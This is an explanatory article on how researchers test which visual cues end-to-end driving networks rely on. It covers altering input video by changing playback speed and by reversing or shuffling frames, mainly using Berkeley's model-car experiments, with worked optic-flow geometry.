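# Testing what cues end-to-end driving networks use by altering their input

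## What is an end-to-end driving network, and why test it by changing its input?

An end-to-end driving network is a neural network that takes in data from a car's sensors, usually camera images, and outputs driving commands or a planned path, with no hand-built stages in between. In the older, modular approach, separate programs detect objects, locate the car, plan a path, and turn that path into movements of the wheel and pedals. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of End-to-End Driving*, count around thirty modules in Stanley, the car that won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge for driverless vehicles. If a modular car brakes for no reason, an engineer can check the modules to find one that reported an obstacle where there was none. An end-to-end network has no separate modules to check, and there is no written record of which properties of its input it learned to respond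 to and which it learned to ignore.

A cue is a property of the input that carries information useful for the task, such as image motion or a lane marking. To find out which cues a network uses, researchers can use input manipulation, which means changing one property of the input, holding the others as constant as possible, and measuring the effect on the output.

### Learning to drive from recordings

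Most end-to-end networks learn by behavioural cloning, in which they are trained to output what a human driver did in the same recorded situation. The idea goes back to ALVINN, a small network that Dean Pomerleau used to steer a car on public roads in 1989. It became prominent again when Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA trained a much larger network to steer an ordinary passenger car, as described in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016).

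They mounted three cameras behind the windshield and recorded video along with the human driver's steering angle. They stored the steering as the inverse of the turning radius, so driving straight is zero, left turns are negative and right turns are positive. By March 2016 they had about 72 hours of driving. They kept only the stretches where the driver was staying in a lane, sampled ten frames a second, and included a larger share of curves, because a network trained mostly on straight road becomes biased towards driving straight.

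Training then repeats the same step many times. The network receives a single image and computes a steering value. A program calculates the squared difference between that value and the human driver's, then slightly adjusts the network's roughly 250,000 parameters to reduce it.

Human drivers rarely drift out of their lane, so the recordings had few examples of how to get back into it. To create more, the team took images from the two side cameras and warped them further to show the road as it would look from a car that was off-centre or angled away from the direction of the road. They paired each image with the steering that would bring the car back within two seconds. On a typical drive from their New Jersey office, the finished system steered about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another.

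NVIDIA's network output a single number. Most of the networks that Tampuu and colleagues surveyed output steering together with either speed or acceleration and braking, and some output waypoints, a series of future positions that a separate controller turns into commands. This choice matters because the output is what an experimenter measures. Changing the input can strengthen, weaken or reverse the steering, but it can only raise or lower the throttle of a car that only drives forwards. Waypoints combine changes in steering and speed over several seconds, so the experimenter has to decide which part of the path to compare.

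### What the training leaves open

This procedure doesn't specify lanes, cars or distances. Bojarski and colleagues point out that they never trained their network to detect the outline of a road, yet such outlines showed up in its early layers. Tampuu and colleagues count a network's ability to learn its own cues as an advantage. At night, the headlights of a hidden car may reflect off other objects, and a network can learn to respond to the reflection, whereas a modular system that reduces the scene to a list of detected objects has already discarded it. But a network can also learn to rely on a cue that no engineer would have chosen.

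Suppose a car approaches a stopped van and the human driver eases off. At least three cues in the recording go with that action.

The van grows in the image from one frame to the next. This growth is part of the optic flow, the pattern of image motion caused by a camera moving through a scene. When a car drives straight ahead, the image moves outwards from the point the car is heading for, and when the car turns, the whole image shifts sideways. Recording optic flow requires only one camera but at least two frames.

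If the car has two cameras side by side, the van also appears at slightly different positions in the left and right images. This difference, called stereo disparity, grows as the van gets closer. In the same way, when a person looks with one eye and then the other, a finger held in front of the nose seems to jump sideways, while a distant tree hardly moves. Disparity can be measured from a single pair of images taken by the two cameras at the same moment.

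Lastly, the driver had probably begun to slow down a little earlier. This slowing is part of the ego state, which is the car's own current motion, such as its speed and turning rate. A network may receive the ego state as numbers from the car's instruments, or it may infer it from the video, since the road surface moves through the picture more slowly as the car loses speed.

A network that relied on any one of these three cues would slow down at about the right moment and match the human driver about equally well. Its training error would be about the same in each case, so training does not steer it towards the cue an engineer would trust. The cue may even differ between training runs on the same data. Tampuu and colleagues report that changing the starting parameters or the order of the training examples can produce a network with qualitatively different driving behaviour.

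On most roads this does no harm, because the cues agree. They conflict when a child steps out in front of a car moving at a steady speed. The child's image grows and the disparity widens, but the car has not started to slow. A network that had learned only to continue its present action, known as the copycat shortcut, would keep driving at the same speed.

### Colouring the pixels that matter

To find out what their network responded to, NVIDIA's engineers first used saliency maps, which colour the parts of an input image that contributed most to the output. *VisualBackProp* (Bojarski, Firner and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method that computes these maps fast enough to run while the car drives. An image network of this kind computes grids of numbers at successive layers that record where in the image certain patterns occur, and the grids get coarser with depth. The method averages the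 grids within each layer, enlarges the deepest average to the size of the one before it, multiplies the two, and repeats this until the result is the size of the camera image, so a region stays bright only if it was active at every depth.

*Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to the steering network, by then called PilotNet. On a marked road, the map highlighted the lane lines and the bottoms of other cars, but not a crosswalk line. On a street without markings, it highlighted the parked cars along the side, and on another road it highlighted the edge of the grass.

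These are sensible places, and the maps take little compute and cover the whole picture without anyone having to guess beforehand where to look. But they don't show which feature the network responds to in each place. A bright patch on a parked car is equally consistent with a network that responds to cars, to the dark line where any object meets the road, or to the car's size as a sign of its distance. *Insights and applications from data driven representation learning* (Yellapragada, 2021), a Berkeley dissertation in vision science, makes this complaint about the PilotNet maps. It says their interpretation was ill-defined and left to the viewer, and calls the method "quantitatively uninterpretable".

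The objection holds even though every pixel in such a map has a number between 0 and 1. Each number describes a place in the image, not a property of what is there, so it doesn't show how much the steering would change if the parked car were nearer. It also has no sign, so a region that pushes the car left looks the same as one that pushes it right. And the calculation uses only PilotNet's five image-processing layers, leaving out the three later layers that turn the image features into a steering value. The NVIDIA team evidently saw that such a map needed checking, because they then manipulated the input by shifting the highlighted pixels sideways and recorded how the steering changed.

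The maps help least with motion. PilotNet received one still image at a time, so its maps had no motion to show. For a network that receives several frames, a map can mark the van in each one without showing whether the output depends on the van getting larger from frame to frame or only on its presence.

### A method from psychophysics

Psychologists had long faced this difficulty with people. Someone who steers well round a bend cannot reliably report which parts of the view guided the steering. Psychophysics avoids relying on such reports by changing a stimulus in measured steps and recording how the response changes. In one classic eyesight test, the observer looks at a ring with a gap in it and names the side the gap is on, while the ring gets smaller. Plotting correct answers against size gives a curve, and the point where it drops is the limit of the observer's acuity. *Psychlab* (2018)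 brought such tests to artificial agents and adds that a flat curve means the property varied has no effect on performance.

The method also works for studying human steering. In *Steering bends and changing lanes*, Okafuji, Mole and colleagues (2018) found that road edges strongly influenced how people steered, and that optic flow had a clear effect of its own. On an ordinary road both cues indicate the same steering, so watching people drive normally would not have separated their effects.

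*A neural network walks into a lab* (2020) recounts how researchers have since varied noise, clutter, contrast and motion coherence in steps in the inputs of neural networks. It also notes that someone trained in machine learning might test a network on a representative sample of inputs, while a cognitive scientist picks inputs from the range where behaviour is most sensitive to change. *PsyPhy* (2016) plots response curves for image-recognition networks, showing accuracy at each level of the stimulus.

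Tests of driving networks are scored differently from recognition tests, which have right answers. No human drove through the altered video, so there is no correct steering to compare the network's output with. The experimenter instead measures how far the output moves from its value on the unaltered recording.

In the stopped-van example, the experimenter would make versions of the recording in which the van grows in the image at half its natural rate, at its natural rate and at double, without changing the offset between the two cameras or any speed supplied as a number. The experimenter would then plot throttle against rate of growth. A slope would show that the network responds to something that changed along with the growth, but not necessarily to the growth itself, because the brightness of each pixel also varies more across the frames in the faster version. Shuffling the frames provides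 a control because it keeps the variation in brightness but removes the orderly growth. A throttle response that remains after shuffling cannot depend on orderly growth. Yellapragada, Anderson and colleagues (2018), in *Motion Selectivity of Neurons in Self-Driving Networks*, used a similar approach with a model car.

Experiments that alter the input suit open-loop testing, which measures the network's outputs on recorded input without using them to drive. In closed-loop testing, the outputs control a real or simulated car and so affect what its cameras record next. NVIDIA's simulator closed the loop with recorded video by warping each new frame to show the view from where the network's steering would have put the car. Closed-loop testing is the better test of driving, but it gives the experimenter less control over the input, because two versions of a scene diverge once the network steers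 differently in them. Open-loop results, however, are a poor guide to safety. Tampuu and colleagues cite a comparison of 45 driving models in which the squared error on recordings correlated only weakly (0.39) with the rate of successful drives. A large shift in steering on an altered video shows that a cue matters to the network, but not whether the car would have crashed.

Holding everything else constant is difficult because geometry links the cues. When a van comes closer, it must grow in the image and also shift between the two cameras' images (disparity). A video with the growth but not the shift shows a scene that cannot exist. Such an input is out of distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data, and the network's response to it may be arbitrary. The experimenter therefore has to balance separating the cues cleanly against keeping the input natural. *Psychlab*'s reading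 of a flat curve also needs care here. If a network can use either growth or disparity to slow down for the van, removing one of them may change nothing, even though the network uses both.

Psychophysics can also offer more than input manipulation. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026), which studies how language models represent quantities, proposes combining behavioural tests with measuring a network's internal representations and intervening on them directly.

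### Driving models since then

The networks of 2016 to 2018 were small and took few inputs. Many current driving models start from a vision-language model (VLM), a large model that takes images and text and answers in text. Adding a part that produces driving actions makes it a vision-language-action model (VLA). *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual inputs as surround-view images from perhaps six to eight cameras, a written instruction, and numbers giving the car's own state (the ego state). For instance, the nuVLA model in *nuReasoning* (2026) takes eight views around the car over several frames, and the car's motion history, and plans a future path.

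*Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes a much larger successor to PilotNet. It receives images from several cameras at several moments and a record of the car's own past motion, writes out a reason for its next manoeuvre, and plans about six seconds ahead as 64 points a tenth of a second apart. The largest version has 7 billion parameters, about 28,000 times as many as PilotNet had in 2016. More inputs give the network more cues that normally agree, and it can take the copycat shortcut directly from the numerical motion history. *Speed in the Blind Spot* (2026) examines how nine open-source vision-language models handle speed in driving scenes.

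The written reason names causes for the decision, but it is itself an output of the network, so experiments on the input are still needed to check it. NVIDIA reports that an extra round of training improved the consistency between the reasons and the paths by 37%, so the two did not fully match without it. The design also lets them differ. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the part of Alpamayo that computes the path uses the language model's internal record of the images, the prompt and the car's past motion as well as the written reasoning. The reason could therefore mention a pedestrian while the path depends on the car's previous speed. Researchers can test this by altering the pedestrian in the input and measuring whether the path changes.

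## Does the network respond to how fast the video plays?

Playing a recording faster speeds up all the motion in it without changing the objects themselves. Yellapragada and colleagues used this to test a network that drove model cars at the University of California, Berkeley. They expected faster video to push both steering and throttle further from zero, and slower video to bring them closer to zero.

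### The cars and their recordings

Karl Zipser, one of the paper's authors, built a knee-high remote-controlled car and drove it with a joystick to collect training data. The project grew into a fleet of one-tenth-scale cars, each with a stereo camera at the front and a small NVIDIA computer that could run a network while the car drove. The cars' top speed was about 9 metres per second.

*MultiNet* (Chowdhuri, Pankaj and Zipser, 2017) describes over 100 hours of recordings from sidewalks, forest trails and unpaved roads, made in several cities and in varied weather and light. Every 33 milliseconds, a car stored its camera images with a steering value from 0 (full left) to 1 (full right) and a motor, or throttle, value from 0 (full reverse) to 1 (full speed ahead). Drivers used reverse only occasionally, to stop abruptly.

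Sidewalks and trails have few of the lane lines that stood out in the PilotNet maps, so a network trained there has to use other cues. The drivers also varied their speed. On some runs they followed another model car and tried to keep an even distance from it. On others they drove slowly near bushes and sped up where there were none. NVIDIA's 2016 network learned only to steer, but a network could also learn to control the throttle from these recordings.

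Like the NVIDIA team, the Berkeley group needed examples of recovering from mistakes, so they let a trained network drive and had a person take over when it went wrong. These corrections made up about 19% of Chowdhuri and colleagues' data. In *Fast Recurrent Fully Convolutional Networks for Direct Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Hou, Hornauer and Zipser (2017) also mirrored every video and reversed the steering to match. This doubled their 700 gigabytes of recordings and kept the data from biasing their networks toward one side.

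### From two frames to ten

The group's early network was very small. It had two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, followed by two layers that combined the results into driving commands. Chowdhuri and colleagues gave it the current left and right camera images together with the pair from 33 milliseconds earlier. They included the earlier pair so that the network could detect motion, and the second camera so that it could detect depth.

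The network predicted ten future pairs of steering and motor values, 33 milliseconds apart. The car acted on the tenth, a delay of 330 milliseconds chosen to resemble human reaction time. On a winding 200-metre loop of sidewalk, the version that also received the type of driving as an input drove without correction about 93% of the time in its ordinary mode.

Yellapragada and colleagues began with a network that fits this description. They generated the input patterns that most strongly activated individual units in its first layer. Judging by eye from these patterns, the units appeared sensitive to motion and stereo disparity. Later layers gave noisier patterns.

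For the playback experiment, the team used a newer network than before, based on *SqueezeNet* (2016). SqueezeNet is a compact image classifier that matched the accuracy of AlexNet, a well-known earlier classifier, with a fiftieth of the parameters. Many of the new network's filters cover a single pixel or a square of three by three pixels, which is too small to show a recognisable pattern. This was one reason the team stopped interpreting pictures of filters and started manipulating the input.

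The newer network received ten frames from each of the two cameras and predicted ten future steering values and ten future throttle values. Yellapragada explains in his dissertation that the predictions were further apart in time than the input frames, so they covered a longer period than the video did.

Hornauer, Zipser and Yu (2017) describe a close relative of this network in more detail in *Learning to Roam Free from Small-Space Autonomous Driving with A Path Planner*. They shrank each picture to 168 by 94 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, two cameras and ten frames, the first layer received 60 grids of this size. At their 30 frames a second, ten frames span about 0.3 seconds. Their car drove at a fixed speed, but the network in the playback experiment also had to predict throttle.

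Hou and colleagues point out that stacking the frames allows the convolutional layers to encode the differences between them. For instance, a filter in the first layer could multiply a pixel's brightness in the newest frame by 1 and its brightness in the oldest frame by −1, then add the two. The result would be zero if the pixel had not changed. Such a filter would detect change but not the direction of movement, and nothing in the network's design requires it to compute more than that.

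### Making the faster and slower clips

The team first chose short clips in which the car's steering and throttle hardly varied, both during the clip and in the period the network had to predict. Speeding up a clip of steady driving should change only the amount of motion per frame. A clip of a car leaving a bend would begin with one pattern of motion and end with another, so speeding it up would also change the proportions of the two. Yellapragada's dissertation mentions a cut-off for how much the driving could vary but doesn't report its value.

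They also kept only clips for which the network already predicted the future driving well. If it had failed on the original clip, a changed output on the altered version would be weak evidence of how it normally drives. The drawback is that this excludes situations the network handled badly.

The network always needs exactly ten frames, so the team changed which moments those frames came from. Taking every second frame of the recording would double the speed, because the ten frames would then cover the time that nineteen originally did. The extra frames come from slightly later in the same recording.

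To halve the speed, the team generated frames between the recorded ones with a published interpolation method, which estimates how the picture looked partway between two frames. Interpolation can leave artefacts, but it spreads the motion evenly over the clip. Showing each frame twice would instead make the picture stand still and then jump by its usual amount.

The altered clips kept the same scenery and, according to Yellapragada, about the same mix of coarse and fine detail. Speeding up a clip also gives the network a fairly natural input. If a car was moving at 3 metres per second, playing the clip at double speed produces video much like that from a car moving at 6, which is still below the cars' full speed. But people and other moving things in the scene would also speed up.

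### What the slopes mean

For each clip, the team plotted the prediction from the normal version on the horizontal axis and the prediction from each altered version on the vertical axis, then fitted straight lines through the points. Zero on either axis meant no steering or no throttle.

If changing the speed had no effect, the points would lie on a line through zero with a slope of 1. With a slope of 1.5, a right turn of 0.2 at normal speed would become 0.3, a left turn of −0.2 would become −0.3, and a clip of straight driving would stay at zero. A slope between 0 and 1 would mean the altered clips produced weaker steering, so at 0.5 every turn would be half as sharp.

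Fitting a line avoids a problem with averaging the changes. In this example the right turn changes by 0.1 and the left turn by −0.1, so the average change is zero even though the network turned more sharply both times.

Throttle needs a little more care because a car driving forwards gives points on only one side of zero. Faster video might multiply every throttle value by 1.2, which would make the line steeper. Or it might add 0.05 to each value, which would raise the line and leave its slope at 1. Either would be a real effect, so the line's height matters as well as its slope.

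As the team expected, faster video made the steering more extreme in both directions and raised the throttle, while slower video brought the steering closer to straight ahead and lowered the throttle.

Yellapragada and colleagues plot this result with fitted lines and describe the direction of the change in words. Neither their text nor the dissertation's gives the slopes, the number of clips or the scatter around the lines. The experiment is therefore good evidence that playback speed affected this network's output, but weak evidence of the size of the effect. Without the numbers, it is hard to compare this effect with that of another cue, or to know whether the network responded to the speed change in nearly all clips or only some.

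### How far the picture moves

Simple geometry shows what the altered playback does to the image. Suppose an object is a distance *Z* ahead of the camera and a distance *X* to one side. In the pinhole model, the standard simplified description of a camera, its image appears at

*x = fX/Z*

pixels from the centre of the picture. Here *f* is the focal length in pixels, which sets how large things appear. Malik, in *Dynamic Perspective*, a Berkeley lecture, starts from this equation (with a minus sign, because a real pinhole turns the image upside down) and derives the optic flow that a moving camera produces. The examples below use a focal length of 500 pixels, which would suit a picture 1,000 pixels wide that takes in a 90-degree view.

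When the camera turns by an angle *θ*, a point at the centre of the picture shifts by *f* tan *θ*. At 1 degree per frame, the shift is 500 × 0.01746, or about 8.7 pixels. A point 100 pixels off centre shifts by about 9.1 pixels if it moves outwards, so most of the picture slides sideways by nearly the same amount. The distance *Z* isn't in the formula, so a nearby bush and a distant building shift by the same amount.

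Driving straight ahead has a different effect. If the car moves forward by a distance *d*, the object is *Z − d* away in the next frame, and its image moves outwards by

*x × d/(Z − d)*

pixels. Take a car that moves 0.1 metres per frame, which at 30 frames a second is 3 metres per second. A point 5 metres away and 100 pixels off centre shifts by 100 × 0.1/4.9, or about 2 pixels. The same calculation gives about 1 pixel for a point 10 metres away, and zero for a point at the centre of the picture, whatever its distance.

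Tripling the playback speed means that the car moves 0.3 metres and turns 3 degrees between one frame and the next. All the shifts roughly triple:

| Movement of the car per frame at normal speed | Point in the picture | Shift per frame, normal speed | Shift per frame, triple speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn of 1 degree | Centre, any distance | 8.7 pixels | 26.2 pixels |
| Turn of 1 degree | 100 pixels off centre, moving outwards, any distance | 9.1 pixels | 27.5 pixels |
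| 0.1 metres forward | Centre, any distance | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 metres forward | 100 pixels off centre, 5 metres away | 2.0 pixels | 6.4 pixels |
| 0.1 metres forward | 100 pixels off centre, 10 metres away | 1.0 pixel | 3.1 pixels |

On a bend, the car turns and moves forward at the same time. If it turns right by 1 degree while moving 0.1 metres forward, the turn shifts the whole picture about 9 pixels to the left. The forward motion moves points away from the centre, by about 2 pixels for a point 5 metres ahead and 100 pixels from the centre. Such a point therefore moves about 7 pixels to the left if it is right of centre and about 11 if it is left of centre. The turn accounts for most of the movement in both cases.

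Yellapragada and colleagues argue that a convolutional network can capture the flow from turning more easily than the flow from forward motion, because it applies the same filters everywhere in the picture. A filter that responds to a shift of a certain size and direction can detect a turn in any part of the picture, whereas the shifts from forward motion vary in size and direction from place to place.

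Shrinking the picture adds to the difficulty. If the 1,000-pixel picture were reduced to the 168 pixels that Hornauer and colleagues used, the 8.7-pixel shift from turning would become about 1.5 pixels, and the 2-pixel shift from forward motion about a third of a pixel. Even the smaller shift is slight from one frame to the next but adds up to a visible movement over ten frames.

### Was the response correct?

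Yellapragada and colleagues describe both responses as correct. This makes sense for throttle, because the faster clip looks like a faster drive, and a human driving faster would usually apply more throttle. But the steering response seems incorrect, given the geometry.

The car in the earlier example moves 0.1 metres and turns 1 degree per frame, so it follows a circle with a radius of about 5.7 metres. This is a gentle bend for a car that can turn in a radius of 1.2 metres. At triple playback speed, the video shows the car moving 0.3 metres and turning 3 degrees per frame, which is the same circle driven three times as fast. As long as the tyres don't slip, the front wheels need the same angle as before.

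A network that estimated the path's curve would therefore increase its throttle and keep its steering the same, giving a steering slope of 1. The slope above 1 for faster video suggests that this network's steering depended on how much the picture changed per frame and did not fully correct for the car's speed. Steering this way could still work well on the original recordings, because at any given speed a sharper turn makes the picture slide faster. The ideal steering may also change somewhat with speed in a real car, since higher speeds affect driving in much the same way as longer delays, according to *Combating the effects of speed and delays in end-to-end self-driving* (2023).

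Another possibility is that the network adjusts the throttle according to the time to contact, which is how long the car would take to reach an object at its present speed. Malik notes that the flow from forward motion is not enough to determine both distance and speed, because an object twice as far away, approached twice as fast, produces the same flow. But the flow is enough to determine the time to contact. In the example, the point is 100 pixels from the centre and shifts 2 pixels per frame, so the time to contact is about 50 frames, or 1.7 seconds. At triple playback speed, it is about 17 frames.

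A driver who was going to reach an obstacle in a third of the time would ease off, as in the example of the stopped van, but the network raised its throttle. This is consistent with the network estimating the car's own speed from the picture and continuing at that speed, which would be a form of the copycat shortcut. It does not show that the network would ignore an obstacle, because the team had selected clips of steady driving, few of which are likely to have shown a car braking for something in its way.

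### Other things that change with playback speed

The result also doesn't show whether the network measured motion. As in the stopped-van example, faster video raises the temporal variance, which is how much each pixel's brightness varies across a set of frames, regardless of their order. The network may have responded to that variance instead.

Suppose a broad shadow lies across the path, and its brightness rises by 2 units with every pixel. If the picture shifts by 2 pixels per frame, a fixed pixel in the shadow changes by 4 units per frame, and its brightness over ten frames has a standard deviation of about 11.5 units. At triple speed, the pixel changes by 12 units per frame and the standard deviation is about 34.5 units. A network that added up this variation over the whole picture would respond strongly to playback speed, even if it didn't detect the direction of any movement.

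In most clips, flow and temporal variance would rise together as playback speeds up, so a plot of output against playback speed cannot separate their effects. Temporal variance also depends on the scene, however. A blank stretch of concrete can slide past without changing any pixel. On fine gravel, a shift of more than a stone's width already gives each pixel an unrelated brightness, so moving faster adds little more variation.

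Speeding up the video also changes the last frame. At 0.1 metres per frame, ten frames normally cover 0.9 metres of road, but at triple speed they cover 2.7 metres. The last frame therefore comes from 1.8 metres further along, where nearby objects look larger and the path may look different. Choosing steady clips reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, and a network could respond to this difference in the last frame without comparing frames.

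Yellapragada and colleagues found that faster video made left turns sharper to the left and right turns sharper to the right. A network could produce this result without using optic flow. The amount of pixel change has no direction, so it could not explain the result by itself, but a single still frame often shows which way the path bends. The network could take the direction of the turn from that bend and its strength from the amount of pixel change. The researchers shuffled the frames to test this possibility.

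## Does the network need the frames in the right order?

Reversing or shuffling the frames of a clip changes only their order, so the temporal variance stays the same but the optic flow changes. A picture that slid left in the original clip slides right in the reversed one, and in the shuffled one it jumps about with no steady direction. Yellapragada and colleagues gave their network both kinds of clip and plotted its predictions against those for the original order, as they had for playback speed.

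### What happened to steering and throttle

Reversing the frames reversed the steering, so a right turn became a left turn. Shuffling them cancelled the steering, and the fitted line lay near zero. The throttle barely changed in either case.

This is hard to reconcile with a network that gets the direction of a turn from a single frame. A path that bends right does so in every frame, whatever their order, so such a network would have kept steering right.

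The team then combined the two manipulations, changing both the playback speed and the order of the frames.

| Change to the clip | Steering | Throttle |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed | Changes direction | Barely changes |
| Shuffled | Falls to about zero | Barely changes |
| Reversed, at different speeds | Still stronger at higher speed | Still higher at higher speed |
| Shuffled, at different speeds | Loses its normal dependence on speed | Still higher at higher speed |

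Clips that were both sped up and shuffled still raised the throttle, even though each recorded frame kept its original blur, so the throttle must have depended on something about the ten frames as a set. Shuffling at normal speed alone would not show this, because a throttle that depended on a single frame, for instance on how blurred the ground looks, might also be unaffected by frame order.

According to the 2018 paper, the team changed the speed of the clips first and then the order of the frames, but Yellapragada's dissertation gives the opposite sequence. This could matter for slow clips, because interpolating between frames that are already shuffled blends views from quite different moments and produces images that no camera would record.

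### Three signals on a brightness ramp

The team inferred from these results that steering uses direction-selective motion, a signal that responds differently to motion in opposite directions, and that throttle uses temporal variance.

Take a picture whose brightness rises by one unit per pixel from left to right, and let it slide left by *v* pixels per frame, as it would in a right turn. Over four frames, a fixed pixel has the brightness values 0, *v*, 2*v* and 3*v*. A network could compute at least three things from them:

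- the mean signed shift, which is the average movement from one frame to the next, counting left as positive and right as negative
- the temporal variance
- the mean adjacent difference, which is the average change in brightness between neighbouring frames, ignoring its sign

At *v* = 1 the values are 0, 1, 2 and 3. Their mean is 1.5 and the squared distances from it are 2.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 2.25, so the variance is 1.25 in any order. The other two measures depend on the order. If the frames arrive as 2, 0, 3, 1, the values change by −2, +3 and −2, so the mean signed shift is −0.33 and the mean adjacent difference is 2.33. Each shuffled row below is an average over all 24 possible orders.

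| Speed *v* | Frame order | Mean signed shift | Temporal variance | Mean adjacent difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 1 | Reversed | −1 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 1 | Shuffled | 0 | 1.25 | 1.67 |
| 3 | Original | 3 | 11.25 | 3 |
| 3 | Reversed | −3 | 11.25 | 3 |
| 3 | Shuffled | 0 | 11.25 | 5 |

The signed shift behaves as the steering did. It changes sign when the frames are reversed, averages zero when they are shuffled, and grows with speed only when they run smoothly forward or backward. The other two measures have no sign, so neither can explain why a right turn became a left one.

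For throttle, the choice is between variance and adjacent difference. Both grow with playback speed in any order, and reversal changes neither. To separate them, an experimenter needs the slopes. If an output were proportional to one of the measures, a plot of altered against original predictions would have these slopes on the four-frame ramp:

| Candidate signal | Slope when reversed | Slope when shuffled | Slope at triple speed, original order | Fits steering? | Fits throttle? |
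|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed shift | −1 | 0 | 3 | Yes | No |
| Temporal variance | 1 | 1 | 9 | No | Yes |
| Adjacent difference | 1 | 1.67 | 3 | No | Only if shuffling raises the throttle |

The slope at triple speed is a poor test of whether the network uses variance or adjacent difference, even though the expected slopes, 9 and 3, are far apart. Throttle has a maximum, so few predictions could rise ninefold. A network that used the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, would give a slope of 3, the same as for adjacent difference.

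Shuffling the frames is the better test. For a signal that changes steadily over the ten frames the Berkeley network received, shuffling multiplies the mean difference between adjacent frames by 3.67. If throttle depended on that difference, shuffling a clip should therefore raise throttle as much as playing the clip 3.67 times faster, however strongly throttle responds to the difference. The team reports that faster video raised throttle and that shuffling had little effect, which favours variance as the cue. The evidence would be stronger if the team gave numerical values for the slopes and included clips of smooth scenes. Adjacent frames of fine gravel already differ so much that shuffling would hardly increase the difference.

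The experiment supports the conclusion that throttle depended on some property of the frames as an unordered set, but it doesn't show that this property was variance. The difference between a pixel's brightest and darkest values also grows with speed and doesn't depend on frame order. The same is true of the blur produced by averaging the ten frames.

### Motion, or only the first and last frames?

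The steering result could also come from a network that compares only the first and last frames. In the ramp example, the signed changes add up to the last value minus the first because everything in between cancels. Such a network would therefore reverse its steering when the frames are reversed and average zero when they are shuffled, without following the motion through the clip.

*RESUME* (2026), which studies efficient ways for language models to process video, uses this cancellation to sort visual signals. A score computed from the average of all frames did not change when the clip was played backwards. A score built from plain frame-to-frame differences changed only through the net difference between the first and last frames, which was enough to change its top answer on about 70% of clips. A score that weighted later moments more heavily changed its top answer on 75% to 86% of clips.

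The scatter in steering predictions on shuffled clips could show whether the network compares the first and last frames or needs smooth motion throughout. No single shuffle of the four-frame ramp gives a signed shift of exactly zero, and one order in twelve keeps the full original shift because the first and last frames stay in place. With ten frames, the shift in a typical shuffled clip is still about half its normal size, to the left or to the right. Predictions would therefore spread widely around a flat line if the network compared the two ends, but cluster close to zero if it needed smooth motion. The team describes only the line, not the scatter around it. In his dissertation, Yellapragada summarizes the steering result more cautiously, attributing it to frame order rather than to optic flow filters, as the 2018 paper did.

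The slopes could also show whether still frames contributed to the steering. Suppose the network adds a share *a* from the visible bend to a share *b* from signed motion, with *a* + *b* = 1 on a normal clip. Shuffling the frames removes *b*, leaving a slope of *a*. Reversing them flips the sign of *b*, giving a slope of *a* − *b*, or 2*a* − 1. A shuffled slope of 0.2 should then come with a reversed slope of −0.6. If the measured slopes did not satisfy this equation, one of the altered clips probably disturbed the network in some other way.

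Shuffled driving video is out of distribution, and this network may output zero steering when its input makes no sense, particularly if left and right turns balanced each other in training. But the throttle stayed near its normal value on the same clips, so shuffling had not disrupted the network as a whole.

### A car driving backwards

A reversed clip shows a realistic event, a car backing up along the path it took. A car reversing round a right-hand bend keeps its front wheels turned to the right and needs a throttle value below neutral. If the network had inferred the car's full movement from the video, it would have kept the steering direction and reversed the throttle. Instead, it reversed the steering and kept the throttle forward.

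The steering error makes sense if the network used only the sideways movement of the image. While the car backs up, its nose swings left and the image slides right, as in an ordinary left turn. In forward driving, which made up nearly all the recordings, that movement reliably indicates which way the car is turning. But the turn is already under way by then, so the network's steering output may partly have reflected what the car was already doing.

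The throttle error shows that the throttle does not depend on whether the flow spreads or contracts, a possibility the playback experiment had left open. If it did, the throttle should have fallen on reversed clips, but it barely changed.

### Why the two outputs differ

The team thinks the split occurs because convolutional filters capture the uniform flow from turning more easily than the radial flow from driving forward.

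A simple case shows why this could push throttle towards variance. Suppose a filter gives +1 for leftward motion and −1 for rightward motion, and a later layer adds up its responses over the whole picture. In a right turn, everything slides left and the sum is large. When the car drives straight ahead, the left half moves left and the right half moves right, so the sum is about zero at any speed. Variance has no sign, so it adds up over both halves instead of cancelling. A layer that kept the halves apart could still subtract one from the other to measure the expansion, so the geometry makes direction harder to use for throttle but doesn't prevent it.

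Another possible explanation lies in the recordings. Drivers often turned both left and right, so a network had to distinguish the two directions to steer. They almost never drove backwards, so the direction of travel was nearly constant and didn't help the network predict throttle, for which the amount of change between frames was enough. Yellapragada leans toward this explanation in the dissertation, arguing that a network learns frame order only where the task makes it relevant, although he adds that researchers still debate whether data or architecture determines what a network learns.

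Retraining the same network on recordings with as much reverse driving as forward driving would help to decide between the two explanations. If its throttle then began to depend on frame order, the original recordings would have been the cause. If the throttle still did not depend on order, the convolutional design would be the more likely reason.

### Supplying the frame differences directly

A designer can also compute the changes between frames beforehand and give them to the network. The controller in *A Robust and Energy-Efficient Control Policy for Autonomous Vehicles with Auxiliary Tasks* (2025) corrects two neighbouring greyscale frames for overall brightness and subtracts one from the other. Pixels that became brighter go into one channel of a new image, pixels that became darker into another, and the rest into a third. The network receives this difference image together with the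 colour frame.

The sign of a brightness change carries information that variance discards, but it doesn't give the direction of motion on its own. If a ramp that gets darker from left to right slides left, each pixel dims, whereas the same slide brightened each pixel on the earlier ramp. To recover the direction, the network has to combine the change over time with how brightness varies across the picture.

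On 900 test images, the controller made larger steering and speed errors with only colour frames than with both colour frames and difference images. With only difference images, it did about as well as with both. This suggests that changes between frames carried most of the information it needed. Even so, the full system estimated speed poorly, with an average error of 8.25 metres per second (about 30 kilometres per hour) over seven test sequences. The tests varied the type of input and the time between frames but not the frame order, so they don't show whether the network used the sign of the changes or only their size.

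### Shuffle tests in video recognition

The Berkeley team modelled its order test on work in action recognition, where networks classify the actions in short videos. In *Temporal Relational Reasoning in Videos*, Zhou, Andonian and colleagues (2017) trained one version of their network on ordered frames and another on shuffled frames. The shuffled version did much worse on Something-Something, which contains short clips of people handling objects. The two versions did equally well on UCF101, which contains YouTube videos of activities.

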